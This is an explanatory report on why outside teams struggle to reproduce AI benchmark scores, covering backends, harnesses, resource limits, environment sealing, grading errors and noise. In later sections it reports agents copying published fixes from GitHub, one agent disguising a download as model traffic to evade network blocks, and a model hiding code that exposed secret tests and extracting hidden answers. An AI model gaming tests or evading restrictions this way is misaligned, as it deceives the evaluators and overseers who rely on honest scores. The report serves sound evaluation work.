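A team that downloads a model's weights doesn't need a provider to run the model, but it must choose an inference backend, the software that loads the weights, formats the prompt and generates the tokens. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared five backends on one GPU, using three small models and six benchmarks. The study tested each combination first at temperature 0 with identical settings, then with random sampling and matched settings, and finally with each backend's defaults.

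With default settings, the variance between backends averaged 0.00190 on a 0-to-1 scoring scale. At temperature 0 with matched settings, it was 0.00074, about 39% of the default variance. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this 39% to the backends themselves and the remaining 61% to sampling and default settings. They describe the split as a sequence of additions, not an exact division, because the causes can interact.

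Much of the 61% is easy to avoid. By default, the vLLM backend stopped after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face software after 20, while Ollama had no limit. Evaluators can remove these differences by setting the output limit and sampling settings explicitly.

The remainder varied greatly between models. Gemma's scores hardly changed at temperature 0, whereas Llama's changed by an average of 0.055 when Masoudian and colleagues replaced the basic Hugging Face software with Ollama. Ollama uses its own converted copy of the weights, which may explain part of the change. But Llama's scores also changed by 0.049 with LangChain, which adds prompt formatting to the same weights and Hugging Face software, so formatting alone can have nearly as large an effect.

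The 39% figure should not be applied to leading models, because all three models tested had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The benchmarks also included no coding or agent tasks. Whatever the exact share, evaluators should record the backend, its version and every generation setting, and compare backends at temperature 0.

### Models that change or disappear

Hosted models also change over time, sometimes under the same name. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) cites earlier studies that documented such silent revisions. The paper adds that a study like its own could not distinguish a revision from ordinary run-to-run variation.

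An evaluator can sometimes detect a change during a test by sending a small fixed set of prompts many times at the start and again at the end. If the answers differ more between the two dates than within each date, something has probably changed, though it could be the serving software rather than the model.

When a service retires a model, the change is easier to detect but harder to work around. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar asked eight open models, all through one commercial service, to identify the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, then ranked the models by how consistently they answered. On 17 August, Sarkar checked whether anyone could run the study again. The service had withdrawn four of the eight models, all on 15 July. Of the 15 models mentioned anywhere in the study, ten were gone.

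These were open models, so the service had withdrawn only its hosted copies. A team with the weights could still run them, and two of the four withdrawn models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, are small enough for a single large GPU. But the team would have to supply its own backend and hardware, and could not tell whether these had caused a different result. A team cannot do this with a closed model. Sarkar recalls that after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

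An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew this finding after discovering that the test program ended any request that took longer than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure, which would wrongly exclude models that reason for a long time. The time limit is the most likely cause of the error, but Sarkar could not rerun the original requests to confirm this because the DeepSeek model has been retired from the service.

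The study can still be checked in part because Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs, which other researchers can re-score and use to repeat several of the analyses. For hosted models, saving every output on the day of the test is therefore the best protection, and it takes little effort.

### What an outsider can hold fixed

In the table, the team with open weights runs them on its own machines. If it rents access from a provider instead, it is closer to the position of a team using a hosted model. A dated version is a name that the provider ties to one snapshot of the model, such as the one from 12 May in the invented record. An undated name may point to a different model each month.

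| Possible cause of a difference | Open weights on own machines | Dated hosted version | Undated hosted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed: keep a copy and check its hash | Fixed only if the provider keeps its word; outsiders cannot inspect the files | Not fixed; record the dates of the test |
| Prompt formatting, including inserted dates | Fixed: save the final prompt | Partly: the provider may add text | Partly, and the added text may change |
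| Sampling settings and output limit | Fixed: set each one explicitly | Fixed where the provider offers the setting and obeys it; look for cut-off answers | The same, but defaults may change |
| Backend and its version | Fixed: keep the same release | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Batch size | Fixed with batch-invariant kernels, at some cost in speed | Not fixed; average several runs | Not fixed; average several runs close together |
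| GPU type | Fixed with the same hardware; higher precision reduces the effect | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Access for a later rerun | As long as someone keeps the files and suitable hardware | Until the provider retires the version | The name may outlast the model that the developer tested |

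## Rebuilding the harness and the test environment

An outside team that has the right model must still rebuild everything the model worked with during the test. For a multiple-choice benchmark, that is little more than a prompt template. But a coding agent may spend an hour installing packages, running programs and reading error messages, so its score also depends on its harness, its token budget, its container's memory and its network access. Two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test", according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

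### How much the harness changes the score

Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

A much larger difference appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long (compaction).

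These two scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. Astra ran at maximum effort for the 62.7% and at high effort for the 99.9%. Changing only the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and from 54.8% to 99.9% at high effort, gains of about 36 and 45 points.

Many journalists compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. The comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

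OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

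On coding benchmarks, harness effects are usually smaller, and some reported effects may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once. They tested seven models in three harnesses (Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup, while switching the model changed 26%.

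Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. This was probably because OpenCode ended the attempt when a reply reached the length limit, which happened 34 times, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. An outside team therefore cannot measure a harness's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's scores.

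Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern when they ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Token use can vary much more than scores. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness changed a model's score by up to 8 points and its tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

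Memory may partly explain the contrast between ARC-AGI-3 and these coding results, because a harness matters most when the information a model needs does not all fit in its context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and changed a harness so that it shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. When two teams' harnesses differ, a good first check is how each one handles long conversations and cut-off replies.

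### A shared harness or the strongest one

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness or give each model the one that suits it best. The case for a shared harness is that differences in scores then come from the models, rather than from a harness tuned to the benchmark for one of them. A simple open-source harness is also easier for outsiders to rerun. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, and their study had to use several releases of Claude Code.

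The argument against a shared harness is that it can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI argues that such a harness understates a model's capability if it omits features the model relies on. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores support it. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness and labels them accordingly.

The choice of harness doesn't always change how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks using a shared harness, each developer's own harness and OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups, though three models is a small sample.

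To reproduce a published score, the outside team should start with the developer's harness, even if it prefers another. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* before it adopted a shared harness. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had reported a score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4. CAIS got 54.7% with OpenAI's harness, Codex, and 50.5% with Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. If CAIS had used only Terminus-2, it would have found a gap of 7.2 points without knowing that the harness probably accounted for more than half of it.

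The remaining three points equal about 22 tasks. CAIS had hidden the repositories' history and blocked access to GitHub, and it gave each task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes. Without OpenAI's settings, nobody can tell whether these conditions or chance caused this remaining difference. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored higher with the simple harness (56.7%) than Anthropic had reported (53.4%).

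### Token budgets

A token budget can stop an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens. On UK AISI's cyber range, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of a separate set of cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The average attempt cost only about $10 at the highest limit, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

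More tokens help less on some other tests. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the institute raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all models stopped improving within the standard budget. The institute's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

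A low token limit can still be sensible. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of cyber tasks they can complete, because without the limit they succeed too often for the estimate to work. The institute acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, but it keeps results comparable between models.

Two teams can also apply the same budget differently. At each step, the harness usually sends the whole conversation again, and most providers charge less for the repeated part, called cached input. Liu and Han found that nearly all input tokens were cached. The budget in the invented record for the 64% case is 2 million tokens of input and output together, but it's unclear whether cached input counts. If it does, the choice of harness matters a great deal, because Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step,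 while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 1.66 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent, not counting any code the agent reads.

Some developers limit steps or minutes instead of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) converts such limits into tokens by measuring how many tokens the agents had used at the point where the published limit would have stopped them. An outside team with the developer's transcripts could do the same.

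### Memory limits and the kill threshold

The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and shuts the container down if its memory use exceeds a kill threshold. If both are set to 16 GB, a brief spike above 16 GB ends the attempt, even if the agent was about to succeed.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends processor and memory resources for each task. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended resources but killed it if it exceeded them. The company that hosted the leaderboard's containers let them exceed their allocation temporarily.

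To measure the effect, Anthropic tested one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no upper limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points in total.

Most of that gain came above the threefold mark. Up to that point, extra resources prevented crashes, but most of the attempts that no longer crashed would have failed anyway, and the change in success was within the noise. Beyond it, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The extra resources were now helping agents solve tasks with methods that had been impossible before.

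One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds.

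Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. The threefold mark also comes from a single benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks use fewer resources, Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. In the invented case, a gain of that size would equal about eight of the 15 missing tasks.

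Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task and choose them so that scores at the lower and upper limits differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points until evaluators know that the two setups match. The invented record lists "16 GB of memory" without specifying which setting this was, so even that fairly detailed record is incomplete.

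For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach, and version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. The generous limits also penalize wasteful agents less. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5.

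Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how a change affects old results. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again, because the tasks or the agents' environment has changed. If the second number changes, they only need to regrade stored outputs. If only the third changes, the old results remain valid. This would keep an outside team from comparing scores from different tests with the same name.

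Other benchmarks also change in ways that affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that in February 2026 it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits. Scores improved significantly, and Epoch AI retested its key models. Because all three changed at once, the improvement alone does not show which change caused it.

### Sealing the environment

An outside team also has to control what enters the container. It can pin packages, fixing the exact version of each so that a later release doesn't change the test. A container image with the right digest already contains the original packages, but it doesn't pin anything the harness or agent downloads during the test. Liu and Han noticed that OpenCode downloads a search program when it first needs one. The download fails without internet access, so they installed the program in advance.

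The harness and the image can also conflict. Dan and colleagues had to repair some older images before two of their three harnesses would install. Those two harnesses and the grader also used different versions of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with the harness's version and the grader crashed, so all 13 counted as failures.

Coding benchmarks often take their tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so the answer may be on GitHub or in the repository's history inside the container. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

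*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain, describes how Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, measured the effect on scores. Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single starting commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked all network access except to approved package registries, the sites where programmers download packages. It then reran two benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, and Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

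| Model and benchmark | Standard conditions | Stricter conditions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh), SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
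| Claude Opus 4.6 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The stricter conditions changed the relative ranking of some models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 under standard conditions but 3.6 points behind under the stricter ones.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and Jain uses the findings to recommend benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which it had no commercial reason to publicise. The stricter conditions also prevented agents from reading ordinary documentation online, so some of the drop may not be due to copied answers.

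An agent that copies a fix might also have been able to write one. Cursor's review of transcripts classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as retrieved fixes. Those successes made up about 55 percentage points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor removed the sources. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

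Teams restrict network access to different degrees. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses, so agents could still reach copies on other sites. Cursor allowed access to approved registries, which might offer a later release of the same package with the bug already fixed. Dan and colleagues allowed the agent to contact only the model, although one agent still tried to disguise a download request as traffic to the model. Some tasks need the internet, however, and Liu and Han dropped eight of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because checking the solution required a public web service.

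If the developer in the invented case had left the history in its containers, the outside team could run the test with and without it to see how much of the 64% depended on the history.

### Tracing the gap of 15 tasks

The gap between 64% and 61% is too small to trace with one run of each setup. Liu and Han calculated that single runs on 445 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about five points. The outside team should therefore begin by rerunning its own setup unchanged and counting the tasks whose outcome changes.

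Suppose the two teams' original runs differed on 65 tasks, split 40 to 25 in the developer's favour as in the earlier example. If the outside team's own runs also differ from one another on about 65 tasks, chance may well explain the gap. If they differ on only about 35, it is worth looking for a cause.

Before paying for more runs, the teams can grade both sets of outputs with the same grader, exclude any faulty tasks, and count the attempts that ended because of memory, time, token or reply limits. Suppose these checks don't explain why the results differ, but the teams compare their records and find four differences in setup. The outside team used a later version of the harness, rebuilt the container images, killed containers that reached 16 GB of memory, and counted cached input towards the token budget.

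The team can now change one of these at a time and keep everything else the same. To save money, it runs each setup five times on only the 65 disputed tasks, which makes 325 attempts per setup. The six setups below cost $5,850 at $3 per attempt, compared with $45,000 for five runs of each on all 500 tasks. The results are invented.

| Setup | Successes in 325 attempts |
|---|---|
| Outside team's setup | 150 |
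| The same, with the kill threshold raised to 48 GB | 158 |
| The same, with the developer's container images | 151 |
| The same, with cached input left out of the token budget | 149 |
| The same, with the developer's harness version | 192 |
| Developer's complete setup | 205 |

The harness version accounts for 42 of the 55 successes that separate the two complete setups. The other changes are small enough to be chance. The team would next read the transcripts of tasks solved only with the older harness, and might find that the newer version stops when a reply is cut off. The team should also run the developer's setup with the newer harness. If the number of successes falls by a similar amount, the harness probably has this effect regardless of the other settings.

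Sometimes the developer's complete setup makes a large difference, but no single change does. Two components may then be acting together. For example, a larger token budget may help only if the harness can condense a long conversation. The team would have to test pairs of changes, starting with the pairs that seem most plausible from the transcripts.

The outside team can use the disputed tasks to find a cause, but not to measure its effect on the whole benchmark, because it chose those tasks for their conflicting results. To measure the effect, the team needs new runs on all 500 tasks with each version of the harness. If these average 63% with the developer's version and 61% with the later one, the team can report both scores and name the two versions.

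## Checking how the answers were scored

In the invented case, the two teams graded both sets of outputs with the same grader before they paid for new runs. Re-scoring is the cheapest independent check because it needs only what the developer stored. A transcript is enough if the grader reads only the agent's answer, but if the grader checks whether a database contains a reservation, the outside team also needs the database as the agent left it.

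### Faults that re-scoring can repair

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a September 2026 audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues tested ten models on 48,662 questions and, where possible, changed one setting at a time. They re-scored the stored answers when the setting applied after the model had answered, such as the rule for matching answers. Testing a different prompt or token limit required running the models again.

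Both kinds of fault can produce the same score. On the benchmark RedSage-Bench, a small model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its responses had to match the correct answers exactly, and 80.0% when the same responses only had to begin with the correct answers. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.3%, on a benchmark called SecEval. The service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected every question because SecEval set a limit of five tokens per answer and the service required a limit of at least 16. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct options. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

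A better matching rule fixes Primus-Merged's score but can't fix GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4 never answered. Anyone who opened the stored outputs would have noticed the error messages at once.

### Matching rules and dropped answers

Some graders drop answers they cannot read. One task in the cybersecurity audit asks for the type of weakness behind a known vulnerability. The grader could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. Because the benchmark excludes unreadable answers, Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. It would have scored 0.2% if they had been counted as wrong. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran it with their own standardised prompts and grading.

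On another benchmark, nine of the ten models had unreadable answers that the grader dropped. When the team restored these answers and gave each the maximum penalty, scores fell by a median of 55.9 percentage points and by as much as 85.4.

Matching rules must also handle different names for the same thing. Security researchers call one group of hackers both APT28 and Fancy Bear, but a strict rule accepts only the name in the answer key. The audit compared the rules two benchmarks use to score answers that identify attackers, and found that a single model's score differed by up to 70 points depending on the rule.

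These are the extreme cases. The choice of answer-extraction rule affected eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. The biggest changes were for models that didn't answer in the requested format. Even so, 1.3 points would be six or seven tasks in the invented case, nearly half the gap between the teams.

The audit's finding about rankings needs more caution. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. But this also changed prompts and token limits, so grading accounts for only part of the movement. The team had to choose between several defensible settings, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on those choices.

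### Graders that reject correct work

A grader can read every answer and still give the wrong verdict. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked four tool-use benchmarks, in which agents work with outside programs such as booking systems. Three experts read 496 complete transcripts and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

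| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Transcripts | Verdicts the experts disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Compares the database with the expected one and checks the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer against a list of claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Compares the agent's commands and their effects with the expected ones | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
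| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the whole attempt | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer asks to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of the remaining flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected changes. The grader marked the agent as failing because its final message didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer asked to cancel.

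Grading errors can also favour the agent. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The grader checked for an unchanged database and found one, so the attempt passed. Of the 11 disputed verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight wrongly failed the agent and three wrongly passed it. A team that rereads only the failed attempts will miss the wrong passes, so its corrections can only raise the score.

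The 18.5% figure depends on the experts being right. They resolved disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often these arose, so some of the 92 cases may be debatable. Each benchmark was also tested with just one model. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present a rival benchmark of their own, Tool-Veritas, whose verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. Its design is sensible because fixed checks decide whether the agent did the work, while a model judges only qualities such as politeness and cannot overturn a failed check. But the 420 cases come from different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison with the other four benchmarks.

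Coding benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI says scoring was unfair partly because some tests require an implementation detail the task never states, so a programmer who solves the problem another way fails. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its own suite and updated 53, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

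A team that finds faulty tasks has to decide whether to keep them. Suppose that 40 of the 500 tasks in the invented case have tests that reject most correct solutions, and that the agent passed five of the 40. Dropping all 40 would raise its score from 64% to 68% (315 out of 460). If the team drops tasks, it must drop the same ones for every system, including any that a system passed.

Answer keys can also be wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, the models' majority answer conflicted with the key on 1,140 questions. An automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them and confirmed an error in the key for 238 (23.8%), but it supported the key on 653. Disagreement between models and the key is therefore useful for choosing which questions to inspect, but it doesn't justify changing an answer without inspection. The 23.8% doesn't estimate the error rate across the benchmarks, because the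 team checked only questions where the models and the key disagreed.

### Model graders that vary

A test suite usually gives the same verdict each time it grades the same code, but a model used as a grader may not. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings. The agent's score ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks) and averaged 69.4%.

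The 18.9-point range probably includes real differences in quality between attempts as well as variation from the grader, because the agent produced new transcripts in every run. The grader added variation in two ways. It first had a model list the key points that a good attempt should cover. The model wrote a new list each time, so the same task could have stricter criteria in one run than in the next. The grader then asked the model for a verdict, which could vary for borderline attempts. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grader uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. The default grading model was GPT-4.1 mini, although the benchmark's paper recommends a stronger one.

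The range also overstates how far a typical run is from the average, because it is the gap between the best and worst of 23 runs. The standard deviation was 5.4 points.

To separate the agent's variation from the grader's, the team could grade one set of 95 transcripts many times. Suppose those scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. If the agent and the grader vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the agent's standard deviation would be √(5.4² − 3²), or about 4.5 points. The team could then repeat the grading with one fixed list of key points to see how much of the 3 points came from rewriting the list. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it.

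Using the same list and grading model each time makes verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The experts disputed a larger share of verdicts from BFCL v4, which grades by fixed rules, than from MCP-Atlas, which grades with a model.

### Successes that came from cheating

When an agent reward hacks, the grader may work as its designers intended and still give credit for work the agent didn't do. METR's time-horizon estimates show how much this can matter.

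In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do it. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a six-hour horizon may take much less than six hours to finish a task that takes a person six hours.

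METR's disqualifications had already cut GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. The choice of scoring rule mattered far more for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one case, the model hid code that revealed parts of the secret test suite in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

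METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The same transcripts give an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR discards the attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or more, so rescoring a handful of them can move the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

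Counting the attempt as a failure seems fair, because an agent that copied the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it may have been able to do the task honestly. The model tested by Dan and colleagues could do so on about two-thirds of the tasks where it had copied solutions. Discarding the attempts avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but it assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left no data for several of the long tasks. Accepting the attempts is the hardest rule to defend for a claim about software engineering. It makes more sense if the question is whether an agent can break out of restrictions, since finding the exploit is then part of the skill.

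Two honest evaluators could publish estimates of 11 hours and 71 hours from identical transcripts, depending on whether they count cheating as failure. Even if both did, their results could differ because they might not identify the same attempts as cheating. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged ones. A second team using other search terms might flag a different set.

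The rule can also change which model looks better, because some models cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, which CAIS built to measure cheating, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The rates may differ on ordinary benchmarks, and they depend on the instructions. Mantas Mazeika of CAIS told IT Brew that telling a model "Do your own work" sometimes helps. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

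Evaluators should therefore write down their rule for handling cheating before they see any scores. They should specify which actions count as cheating, with borderline examples such as looking up a published fix. They should also specify how they will search for cheating, who will decide, and whether a confirmed case becomes a failure, a discarded attempt or a new attempt with the shortcut closed. A new attempt gives the best evidence of what the agent can do without cheating, but it requires access to the model. Evaluators can use the same document to specify how they will handle crashes, refusals and unreadable answers. If an evaluator chooses among 11, 71 and 270 hours after seeing the scores, readers can't tell whether the choice was made in good faith.

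### A procedure for re-scoring

Once the rule is in place, the outside team draws a random sample from all the developer's attempts, including failures and attempts nobody flagged. Two qualified people grade each transcript without seeing the official verdict or each other's grades. If the sample mixes attempts from both teams, the graders shouldn't know which team ran each attempt.

Suppose two graders each score the same 100 of the developer's 500 transcripts. Both accept 58 and both reject 32. The first grader alone accepts six, and the second alone accepts four. They agree on 90%, but two people who accept most attempts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first grader accepted 64% and the second 62%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 × 0.62 + 0.36 × 0.38, or about 53%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 47 percentage points that they achieved, which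 is (90 − 53) / (100 − 53), or about 0.79. A value near zero would mean that the scoring rule is too vague to apply, and the team should rewrite it and grade a new sample.

The graders then discuss the ten disputed attempts, accept two of them, and compare all 60 attempts they accepted with the official verdicts. The test suite had passed 64 of the 100 attempts. Five of those used a shortcut, and three were wrong in ways the tests missed. The tests had also rejected four correct solutions.

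| Rule | Score in the sample |
|---|---|
| Official test suite | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Graders' verdicts, with shortcuts as failures | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Graders' verdicts, with shortcut attempts discarded | 60 of 95 (63%) |
| Graders' verdicts, with shortcuts as successes | 65 of 100 (65%) |

The report should name the rule chosen beforehand and also give the score under the other rules. The same applies to choices unrelated to cheating. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once and found two equally defensible ways to combine the results. Switching between them changed four of the eight rows in the ranking table and moved the study's main figure by about seven points.

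Reporting several versions of an analysis can also show which conclusions hold across them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, treating the human completion times in different ways. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

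A sample of 100 can reveal a badly broken grader but is too small to explain a three-point gap. In the example, the graders lowered the official score by four points, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The experts in the tool-use audit spent 89 hours on 496 transcripts, or nearly 11 minutes each. At that pace, grading all 1,000 transcripts from both teams would take about 180 hours. The teams could start with the 65 tasks on which their results differed, which would take about 23 hours but would miss any grading errors on tasks where the official verdicts agreed.

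## Deciding whether two results agree

If a gap remains after the two teams have regraded their outputs and matched their setups as closely as they can, they have to decide whether it is larger than chance would produce. The answer depends on how many times each team ran the test and whether both used the same tasks.

### Two sources of chance

Run-to-run variation is only one of the ways in which chance affects a score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. A benchmark's 500 tasks are a sample of the problems its designers could have used, and another 500 might have been slightly easier. The variances of the two kinds of noise add up:

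variance of a score = variance from the choice of tasks + run-to-run variance

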